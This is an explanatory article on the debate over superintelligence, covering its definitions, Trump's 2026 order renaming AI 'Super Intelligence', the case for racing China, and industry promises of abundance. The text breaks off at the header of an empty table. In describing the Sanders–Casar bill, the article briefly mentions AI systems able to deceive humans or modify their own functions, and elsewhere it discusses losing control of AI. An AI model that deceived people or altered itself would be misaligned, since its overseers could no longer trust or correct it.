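# What public figures say about the race to superintelligence

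## What "superintelligence" means and how it entered politics

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and strategy. The word usually refers to something nobody has built yet, but several large technology companies have made it their stated goal. The "race to superintelligence" refers to the competition among those companies, or between the United States and China. Politicians, company heads, researchers and commentators disagree about whether such systems are coming, whether anyone should build them, and who should decide. Since September 2026 they have also disagreed about the word itself, because US President Donald Trump has ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

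### Definitions

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaking colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition at the center of much of the present dispute.

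Most people now use the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. He defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It might think as a person does but far faster, consist of a great many minds working together, or think better than a person can. Because it must exceed humans in "virtually all" domains, a chess program doesn't qualify, and neither would a system that outdid every living mathematician but couldn't run a small business.

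Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold than superintelligence, means AI that matches humans across the range of cognitive tasks, though speakers differ on what counts as matching. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses an economic test: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two people can predict AGI by the same date and mean different things if one uses that test and the other requires the full range of human thought. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the usual ordering, in which superintelligence surpasses AGI, and describes both as still theoretical.

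Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does further research, whereas AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability. Good described this loop, but it can start with a much less capable machine than the one he had in mind, since a system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else might be enough. The loop could also stall if each improvement were harder to find than the last or had to wait for chips and experiments. A company might in principle reach superintelligence without the loop, through ordinary research led by people.

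*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that distinguishes the process of self-improvement from its product, superintelligence. Wang finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over either "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". In this debate, losing control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A thousandfold is far beyond Bostrom's "greatly". One person can use "superintelligence" to mean something like an unusually good research institute while another means something no institution could hope to supervise, and some of their disagreement about danger will come from that difference alone.

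### From specialists to heads of state

For decades, the word "superintelligence" was used mainly by philosophers, science fiction readers and a few researchers worried about AI risk. Companies took it up in 2023, when two open letters put the dangers of AI on front pages. That May, OpenAI's leaders published a post on the governance of superintelligence, and in July the company set up a team to find ways to control it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. That summer Mark Zuckerberg reorganized Meta's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Legislators began using the term later that year. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included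 "artificial superintelligence" in a US bill on AI testing, and by December more than 100 British parliamentarians had joined a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Trump used the word before the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, and a day later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence.

A method from communication research can help analyze Trump's short line at the UN. Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, argued in 1993 that framing an issue means selecting some parts of it and making them stand out, in a way that promotes a particular problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American news. In that frame, the problem was a foreign civil war, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was that this was atheistic aggression, and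 the remedy was American support for the other side. A short statement need not contain all four parts, and its omissions also matter, because listeners are less likely to think about a possibility that nobody has mentioned.

"Whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said, in Roll Call's account. He added that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that "we're going to keep it that way". The problem, as Trump frames it, is that somebody else might win. The cause is rivals, China above all, and also what he called elsewhere in the speech a "globalist scheme to control" AI, which he again opposed. His judgement, mostly implied by the word "win", is that an American lead is good and losing it would be bad. The remedy is to stay ahead and refuse international control. Trump's statement does not allow for the possibility that the winner might fail to control what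 it had built, which is theüossibility both Good's proviso and Wang's warning address. Sorting a statement this way doesn't establish whether it is true, but it helps identify the claims the speaker would need to defend. Trump's main claim is that AI development is a contest with a finishing line and a single winner.

### The order that renamed AI

Trump used the same speech to propose a new name for AI. He told the assembly that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and said, "It's not fake. It's actually amazing" (Schwartz, 2026, *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*). *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported the plan the same day. Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 votes were cast, 65% of them for "super intelligence", according to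 *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The eventual order cites no other consultation.

That order is Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump signed it on 29 September, the same day as the White House Accord with leaders of six technology companies. Agencies must, to the "maximum extent permitted by law", replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that isn't a statute. Lawyers at Wiley Rein stress in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless an agency, the president or Congress changes them later.

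The order defines its new term, Super Intelligence, by reusing the definition of AI in Title 15 of the United States Code. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. A spam filter qualifies, as does a model that forecasts hospital admissions. The definition has no threshold of ability, though such a threshold is all that the word means in Good's and Bostrom's sense. It also describes only systems whose objectives are set by people, while much of the worry about superintelligence is that a system might pursue objectives that nobody gave it.

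This was supposed to be a stopgap. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit proposed legislation. According to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), written by a lawyer who advises on privacy and AI, the submission has to address a federal definition of "super intelligence", possible changes to the places where statutes refer to AI, and any further executive action. Wiley Rein's lawyers expected Kratsios to build on his 23 September speech to the UN Security Council. In that speech, he spoke of economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued against new international structures that could constrain innovation. None of these policy aims provides a test for how capable a system has to be to count as superintelligent.

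The 60 days ran out on 28 November. It isn't clear whether Kratsios met the deadline. The order asks him to submit a text but doesn't require him to publish it, so a draft could exist that few people outside the White House have seen. On 6 December Giella was still giving the borrowed definition of the term.

Trump and his staff have given several reasons for the change. In the order, Trump says that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old name came into use, and that frontier systems (the most capable models at a given time) do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) similarly argues, in Stanciuc's summary, that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. John McCarthy coined that name in 1955, in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, and it's reasonable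 to think it understates what the systems of 2026 can do. But the argument concerns frontier systems, and the order applies the new name to everything from those systems to spam filters.

*Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) gives a plainer explanation, treating the label as part of an effort by the president and technology executives to shift the narrative about an unpopular product. This fits the order of events, since an online poll and a complaint that the old word sounds fake both came before any attempt at a definition. It also fits Trump's habits, since he had already renamed the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense.

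The new name quickly met resistance. On 30 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Trump called people who stick to the old term "the enemy". In *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (Litt, 2026), David Litt, a former speechwriter for President Obama, argued that the shared language about AI already emphasizes intelligence far too much and artifice far too little, and that the new name drops artifice altogether. On 13 November, with every flight in the United States grounded, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'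 Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) collected the mockery that followed, but allowed that Mullin almost seemed to be joking.

The name has spread unevenly within the executive branch. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported in early October on a new body under the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the voluntary technical standards for AI, announced that it was updating its communications. Giella found officials mostly compliant, but their pages use both names. The Department of Energy announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects on its list have "AI" in the name. Congress has not adopted the new name. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in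 *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a draft bill from early December titled the SAFE AI Act, in the same newsletter that covers the White House's "SI Force".

### One word for two things

The renaming gives the government a second name for AI. Dickey points out that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings and not in others. That is a nuisance for lawyers, but the larger problem is that the second name was already in use for something that some people want to outlaw.

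Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill six days before Trump signed the order. It would outlaw "superintelligence", which Roll Call describes as covering AI that surpasses human thinking across many fields and AI that could destroy humanity. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. But in the vocabulary that federal agencies now have to use, "ban superintelligence" sounds like a ban on all AI, including the medical systems that Casar wants to keep. Conversely, a reader who knows Bostrom's meaning could think the Energy Department was announcing that the government is funding machines that outthink humanity, when much of the money goes to tools for particular scientific problems.

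Giella notes that the industry typically writes the term as one word, while Trump's version is two capitalized words. The difference is lost in speech, and writers drop it too. Both Giella's article and the summary above Dickey's give the federal term at one point as "superintelligence". Trump himself switches between the two senses. On 4 December he said, "It's not artificial, it's super," which is about the brand name. He then added that it might at times be "too super" and called for a little care, which sounds like a worry about what the machines can do.

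Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has tried to keep the older meaning. In a post on 1 December he guaranteed that from next year Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it meant a frontier language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". The legislature and the executive would then use the same two letters for different things. Marketing explains Trump's choice of name well enough, and there is no evidence that he meant to muddle the debate about a ban. But if Congress adopted his usage in statute, anyone drafting a ban would have to find another term or describe the forbidden system by what it can do. Such descriptions would still apply if the name changed, and Sanders and Casar's bill already uses some. It also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive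 humans, or to modify their own functions.

### What people disagree about

People who use the word in its older sense disagree mainly on four questions. The first is how likely superintelligence is, since some think the idea is confused or the obstacles are permanent. The second, among those who think it likely, is how soon it will arrive. A person who expects it in three years will accept sacrifices and risks now that would look absurd to someone who expects it in fifty. The third is how desirable it would be, which depends partly on whether developers can make such a system's aims match human intentions and partly on what sort of life people would want alongside it. The fourth is who should govern it: the companies, national governments, an international body, or voters, who so far have had little say.

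A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. Wang expects superintelligence soon, holds a senior post at a company trying to build it, and warns leaders against a "handover" of society to AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he declined to endorse their ban, preferring "a more measured approach". Sanders wants Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, to agree on a ban, while Representative Ro Khanna, also a Democrat from California, urged them to start with basic inspections and safety standards.

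## The case for winning the race

Trump's line at the UN, "whoever wins superintelligence wins", condenses an argument others had already made at length. They argue that AI will determine which countries hold military and economic power, that China will go on developing it whatever the United States does, and that an American law slows only the companies that obey it. They also consider the harms people fear from AI speculative or manageable, whereas coming second to an authoritarian rival would be a definite loss and might be a permanent one. Some who accept this argument would prefer a world without a race, but they think that if the United States refused to compete, the race would continue and another country would win.

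### From an essay to a national plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that is probably still the fullest statement of the case. He estimated that the computing power companies use to train their models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, for a combined gain of about tenfold. If these trends continued, he found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 a model could do the work of an AI researcher. Companies could then run millions of copies at once, and he thought the copies might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expected this process, called recursive self-improvement, to produce superintelligence by the end of the decade.

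Aschenbrenner's military argument rests on the possibility that AI could squeeze decades of weapons research into a few years. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with technology perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies and lost few people of its own. Aschenbrenner reasoned that a country that reached superintelligence slightly late might be as outmatched as Iraq was, and that even its nuclear weapons might not deter an attack. He therefore wanted AI companies to guard their secrets far more closely, and he expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. He considered controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and thought a comfortable lead over China would give American researchers some months to work on it. He later started an investment fund that bets on the AI boom he had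 predicted.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put a similar idea first in its annual list of recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI and data center companies and top priority in defense procurement for the equipment they need. The commission described AGI as matching or exceeding people in all cognitive domains and outdoing the sharpest human minds at every task. This description is much closer to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence than to the economic test in OpenAI's charter.

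Vice President JD Vance has argued for winning the AI race without appealing to superintelligence. On 11 February 2025, he told heads of government at the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned the Europeans that heavy regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and advised them to be suspicious when a big established company asks for safety rules. He also promised that AI would make workers more productive and never replace them, which is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's forecast of machines that do their own makers' jobs. Three months later, Vance sounded less sure of himself when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to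 be getting out of hand. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

The White House made this argument policy in July 2025 with *Winning the Race*, usually called America's AI Action Plan. In it, three officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, wrote that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits, and they compared the contest to the space race. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions, most of them meant to remove rules, speed up the construction of data centers, and sell American AI to allies while keeping the best chips from adversaries. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, calls it a blueprint for accelerating innovation while reducing federal scrutiny. That describes most of the plan, but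 it also has the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research into how to understand and control them.

### Trump against the slowdown

In September 2026 some of the people expected to win the race proposed slowing it down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon endorsed the idea. Two days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major supplier of chips for advanced AI, was being interviewed at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when President Trump phoned, and Huang put him on speakerphone.

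During an on-stage call with Jensen Huang, Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" and "the whole thing is a hoax," according to Scribner's *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (2026). He said opposition to AI helps people who don't want America to succeed, who "could be political people. It could also be China." Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir," and the crowd applauded, according to Stanciuc's *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (2026).

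That evening Trump wrote three posts on Truth Social, quoted in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026). "Whoever wins AI — wins!" he wrote, claiming a large lead over China and everyone else. He said there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, and warned people not to "kill the Golden Goose". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ, and that the country already had one. He added that the government held "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over the companies, and that his administration had already stopped people such as Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things.

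The posts don't fit well with the phone call, in which Trump saw no danger. They implied that something needed controlling and that he was the one controlling it. His administration had blocked two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks that June. He seems to oppose control by anybody else, whether Congress, foreign governments or the companies acting together, more than control itself.

He also doubted the executives' sincerity. He asked on social media when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals. These accusations conflict, since the same rules can't both ruin Anthropic and entrench it. If Trump was right that regulation would ruin the companies, the simplest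 explanation for the executives' request is that they were worried.

A week later, on 21 September, Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. He wrote that the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in twelve years were now predicting that AI would, and that this was "more of a Hoax". Scepticism can be reasonable, since many forecasts of catastrophe have failed, including Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction of worldwide famines in the following decade. But climate change is a bad example. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) notes that he claimed the planet had been cooling, which NASA refutes. Past failures are also a reason to ask the next forecaster for good evidence and then read it. In the same post, Trump promised to be careful and said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement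 agencies "will rein things in if we have to".

### What Huang argues, and what Nvidia sells

Huang agreed with Trump on the phone, but his own argument is more careful. He called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science". He also praised the "great courage" of Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic had set off the alarm that week, and said that organizations should take whistleblowers seriously. He thinks a company that feels out of control should pause or pace its work. But he rejected the idea that a country has to pick between fast innovation and safety, calling it a false choice, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

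He is right that the two often go together. Brakes made faster trains practical, and a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The dispute is over whether they always go together. Amodei complained that capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to check them. If so, companies do have to choose between the two for as long as the gap lasts. Huang's advice to the company that feels out of control also leaves the judgement to that company, which is under pressure from competitors.

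Nvidia has gained more than any other company from the building of AI infrastructure, and its shares fell 3.4% on the day of the call as investors worried that a slowdown would cut spending. Huang raised the question of motive himself at a Goldman Sachs conference the week before, when he said of AI and cybersecurity, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem." The remark applies to anyone in the industry with something to sell, including Nvidia. Nvidia's financial interest doesn't make Huang wrong, just as Anthropic's doesn't make Amodei wrong, but it is a reason to weigh his arguments more heavily than how confident he sounds.

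Huang's idea of winning also suits a company that sells chips. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, then softened this in a statement that America must win by racing ahead and attracting the world's developers. On this view, the winner is the country whose chips and software everyone else builds on, so a sale to a Chinese customer can count as progress for America.

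### Two arguments that share a slogan

Aschenbrenner and Huang both want America to win, but they see the technology very differently. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence within a few years and compares it to the atomic bomb. He thinks it could overturn the balance of power, and he wants a democracy to own it. Huang and Vance, along with Trump in most of his statements, treat AI as an enormous but ordinary technology that poses no risk of extinction, and they want American companies to lead the market for it. Trump told Huang that AI was "the oil of the next 20, 25 years".

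The argument for market leadership doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence. The usual precedent is Huawei, a Chinese company that sold cheap, capable network equipment around the world. By the time the US government decided this was a security problem, many countries had built their phone networks around the equipment and found it expensive to remove. If AI becomes part of every hospital, bank and army, the countries that supply it will have influence over the ones that buy it. This is a good argument for keeping American products competitive, but it gives much less support to the claim that the loser can't recover after a single decisive moment. In the case of oil, for example, no country won a decisive victory, and Japan grew rich by importing it.

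The two aims lead to different policies on chip exports. Someone who expects a superintelligence sees advanced chips as the scarce ingredient, so each one sold to a rival shortens the lead. If the goal is market leadership, however, refusing to sell gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and a reason to improve. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful though no longer leading chip, to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Huang's reasoning supports that decision, while Aschenbrenner's counts against it. The aims also conflict over open models, which anyone can download and run. The Action Plan encourages American companies to release them so that the world builds on American technology, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the labs' most valuable work protected by the sort of security that governments use for weapons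 programs.

Politicians may see little need to decide whether superintelligence is coming. If it is, they can say, America had better own it, and if it isn't, racing will still give America the best industry. This is probably the most persuasive form of the case, and it explains how people who deny the premise of *Situational Awareness* can back much of its program. But it holds only if the race itself adds no danger. If haste makes people more likely to lose control of what they build, racing could be the worse policy in the very case where superintelligence is coming. Trump avoids this difficulty by calling the danger a hoax, but Aschenbrenner accepts the danger and so needs an answer.

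### What would count as winning

Advocates' favorite historical comparisons have clear endings. The Manhattan Project ended with a working bomb, and the space race ended, for most people, with the Moon landing. AI development has no agreed endpoint. Trump has never said what would count as winning, and since he holds that the United States is already ahead "by a lot" and must stay there, his version might be better described as an effort to keep a lead indefinitely. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him assigning the task force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World".

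The Action Plan's measure, the largest ecosystem, is observable but a matter of degree. A country with 40% of a market hasn't lost in the way that Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Aschenbrenner and the commission come closer to defining a finish line, since both name a capability that somebody will reach first. But the value of reaching it first would still depend on what the winner did next. A government that got superintelligence six months early and used it to design medicines and process tax returns would have no more power over its rival than before. For second place to be a disaster, the winner would have to use its lead to gain power over the other side, by disarming it, crippling its AI program, or making threats it couldn't resist. Aschenbrenner comes close to saying this when he imagines the United States, once it was clearly going to win, using its position to offer China a settlement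 that included a share of the peaceful benefits and an assurance of noninterference. Politicians seldom discuss such terms in their speeches about jobs and data centers.

### How long a lead lasts

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a lead may not last. The American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from developing its own bomb, which it tested four years after Hiroshima with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project. Gaps in AI have often been shorter. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, the following January, and let anyone download it. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the thing can be done, and they can hire people who did it and study the finished product.

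Advocates have two replies. One is that running millions of AI researchers takes a great many chips, so a stolen or copied model is worth less to a country with fewer chips. American export controls are meant to ensure that China has fewer. This argument seems right, but only advocates who are willing to restrict Nvidia's sales can use it.

The other reply is that recursive self-improvement would stretch any gap. If automated research does ten years' work in one, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. That could be a large advantage, but not necessarily a permanent one, because the follower would begin the same acceleration six months later. If improvements then became harder to find, the follower would catch up. The leader could prevent this by acting against its rival while still ahead, but the rival would presumably foresee that. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr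 Wang made this objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state that saw a rival close to dominance would be likely to sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with physical attacks, and they advised against an American Manhattan Project for that reason. All three care about the competition with China. Two months earlier, Wang had bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* to tell Trump that America must win the AI war.

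### Whether the winner could control it

A lead over China doesn't help if the winner can't control what it has built. In the Action Plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio admitted that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, but they treated this mainly as an obstacle to using the systems in defense. Aschenbrenner proposed using part of the lead for safety work, since a country that is two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still reach superintelligence first.

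This works only if the lead is small enough that Americans have a reason to hurry and large enough that they can stop hurrying. There may well be a range in which both hold, but somebody has to decide when to use the lead to slow down. September 2026 looked like a chance to do so. Trump was claiming to lead "by a lot", and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who know their own models better than anyone in government, were asking for time. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a large lead makes it possible to grant such a request, but Trump gave the lead as a reason to refuse it. He could answer that leads vanish, which is true, but then there may never be a time when the US can use its lead to slow down.

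Sacks answered that nobody was stopping them. If a company's unreleased models frighten it, he wrote on 13 September, it should slow down and stop pretending that it needs anyone's permission. Amodei had already said that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough, and he wanted common standards among democracies and negotiations with China. The advocates of winning say that the United States can't hold back alone because China would take its place. If that is sound, it is hard to see why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to a company with competitors. They could reply that companies are easier to coordinate than countries because one government has authority over them, but that would support the rules they oppose.

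Trump's answer, prosecutors and a smart president, could deal with a company that sells a dangerous product or an executive who hides a test result. But it depends on people being able to stop the system once they notice the problem, and prosecuting someone after a loss of control wouldn't restore it. Someone who thinks a loss of control is impossible can be content with law enforcement. Huang seems to think it is impossible, but calling a prediction unscientific doesn't prove the opposite.

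### "Too super"

Trump's tone changed slightly after September. Even at the UN, he had promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). But on 24 September the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in a headline that he would make regulating AI a key topic of his talks with Xi Jinping. The White House Accord of 29 September called for stronger internal controls and reviews of AI models. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The Super Intelligence Force, which followed on 4 October, is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as the companies.

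Trump departed most clearly from the "hoax" line at a campaign rally in Arizona in mid-October. He told the crowd that super intelligence might in certain cases turn out to be "too super", and that the government would need to keep an eye on those cases. Kommersant reported the remark to Russian readers in *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ* (2026), or "Trump agreed that AI needs 'looking after'". The concession was modest, and he had already hinted at it on 21 September when he promised to rein things in if necessary, but saying that something might become too powerful is inconsistent with calling it a hoax.

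Trump has not let it interfere with building. In early November, with opposition to data centers growing, he posted that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and would work with states that wanted to become rich "by having them". He added that "They are GOLD" and that only foolish leaders would refuse, according to Previty's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The plural suggests that he was using "Super Intelligence" to mean the data centers themselves. On 28 November he scolded the Fox News journalist Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence", according to Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). His "too super" remark of 4 December repeated the line from Arizona. He has not yet said what would count as too super or what he would do about it.

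## The promise of abundance from those who build it

Trump's case for superintelligence is mostly about who gets it first. The people who build AI more often argue that everyone should want it, because a machine smarter than the best scientists would find cures and cheap energy sooner and make almost everything cost less. In their argument, it matters much less which country or company wins. Five well-known versions come from Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, and from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All five have a financial or career stake in the technology. They use similar language but disagree about what the machine would be and who would control it.

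### Intelligence and energy

"Abundance" has a fairly definite economic meaning here. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) measures it by falling prices, because when a good gets cheaper, everyone who buys it in effect gets a raise. He wants to put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop, each producing more of the other, until all physical goods are as cheap as pencils. He thinks the planet could then easily hold 50 billion people. Altman also focuses on intelligence and energy in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), describing them as ideas and the means to carry them out. He writes that these have long been the limits on human progress and that both will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

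Altman says AI already helps researchers make better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and the money AI earns pays for more data centers. Eventually, he says, robots could mine the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. Once machines build the data centers too, he says the cost of intelligence should fall close to the cost of electricity. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a second. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about five thousandths of a cent.

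Hassabis, who shared a 2024 Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, emphasizes science. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reports his forecast of "radical abundance" and a golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reports his much bolder suggestion that colonizing the galaxy might begin in 2030. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, focuses on more everyday benefits, with expert medical diagnosis in the next few years, plentiful renewable power before 2040, and a cheap AI companion for anyone who wants one.

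If the benefits are this large, delaying AI harms people. Andreessen puts this in the harshest terms, writing that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths and that letting people die for want of it is "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) objected that hardly anyone wants to slow AI in medicine, and asked about the lives AI might end. Even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh the deaths caused by delay. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI ended all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. But more than eight billion people are alive, so if the same delay cut the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, it would save more than 80 million lives in expectation. Andreessen's conclusion therefore holds only if the risk is tiny or delay would do almost nothing to reduce it, and he argues for neither. He lists "existential risk"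 as one of the names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

### What AI had delivered by late 2026

Hassabis has the best example so far. In about 50 years of laboratory work, biologists determined the structures of some 150,000 proteins. AlphaFold, a system built by his company DeepMind, predicted the structures of about 200 million, and the company gave them away. More than three million researchers in 190 countries now use it, he told Stanford's president in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June. He also admitted that one such success wasn't enough. He said there should be 20 AlphaFolds, and that the industry should "actually cure cancer" instead of talking hypothetically about curing it.

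Hassabis's own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, still has far to go. Google's parent Alphabet created it in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, and it raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. In February it hoped to begin human trials by the end of the year, but in October it was still preparing its first application to begin them, according to The Paper (2026), a Chinese news site. Hassabis hopes to cut the discovery stage from years to months, which would be a great help, but new drugs would still have to go through human trials. Most drugs that enter trials fail, and a better model of a protein doesn't shorten the years that doctors need to learn whether patients live longer.

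AI can also design new proteins, and some of them bind to their intended targets in laboratory tests. This is useful because a laboratory can make many designs and keep the ones that work. But a protein that binds to its target may still be toxic, break down in the body, or do nothing for the disease.

Suleyman cites medical diagnosis as evidence. Microsoft's MAI-DxO solved 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% and needed costlier tests. The system had to ask questions and order tests step by step, which is closer to medical practice than a multiple-choice exam. However, the doctors worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines. The journal picks unusual cases, whereas doctors in a clinic must also recognize the many patients who have nothing seriously wrong.

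Altman's forecasts about research have held up well. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could find novel insights, and in May an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He also wrote that scientists were already reporting that they were two or three times as productive as before, but such self-reports are weak evidence of how much more they discover.

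The largest promises are economic. Suleyman cites Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's hope for 10% annual growth worldwide, and Hassabis expects ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed.

Hassabis finds it astonishing that economists keep asking where AI is in the GDP figures. He has a point, since big technologies often take a long time to raise productivity. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories made their big productivity gains in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned them around electric motors. GDP also leaves out much of the value people get from free products such as AlphaFold. But we would also expect a slow start if the promise were exaggerated, so the history of electricity can explain why the gains are missing but isn't evidence that they are coming.

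### Whose superintelligence?

The five men are promising rather different machines.

| Who and when | Promise | Kind of system | Who would hold it | Risk admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
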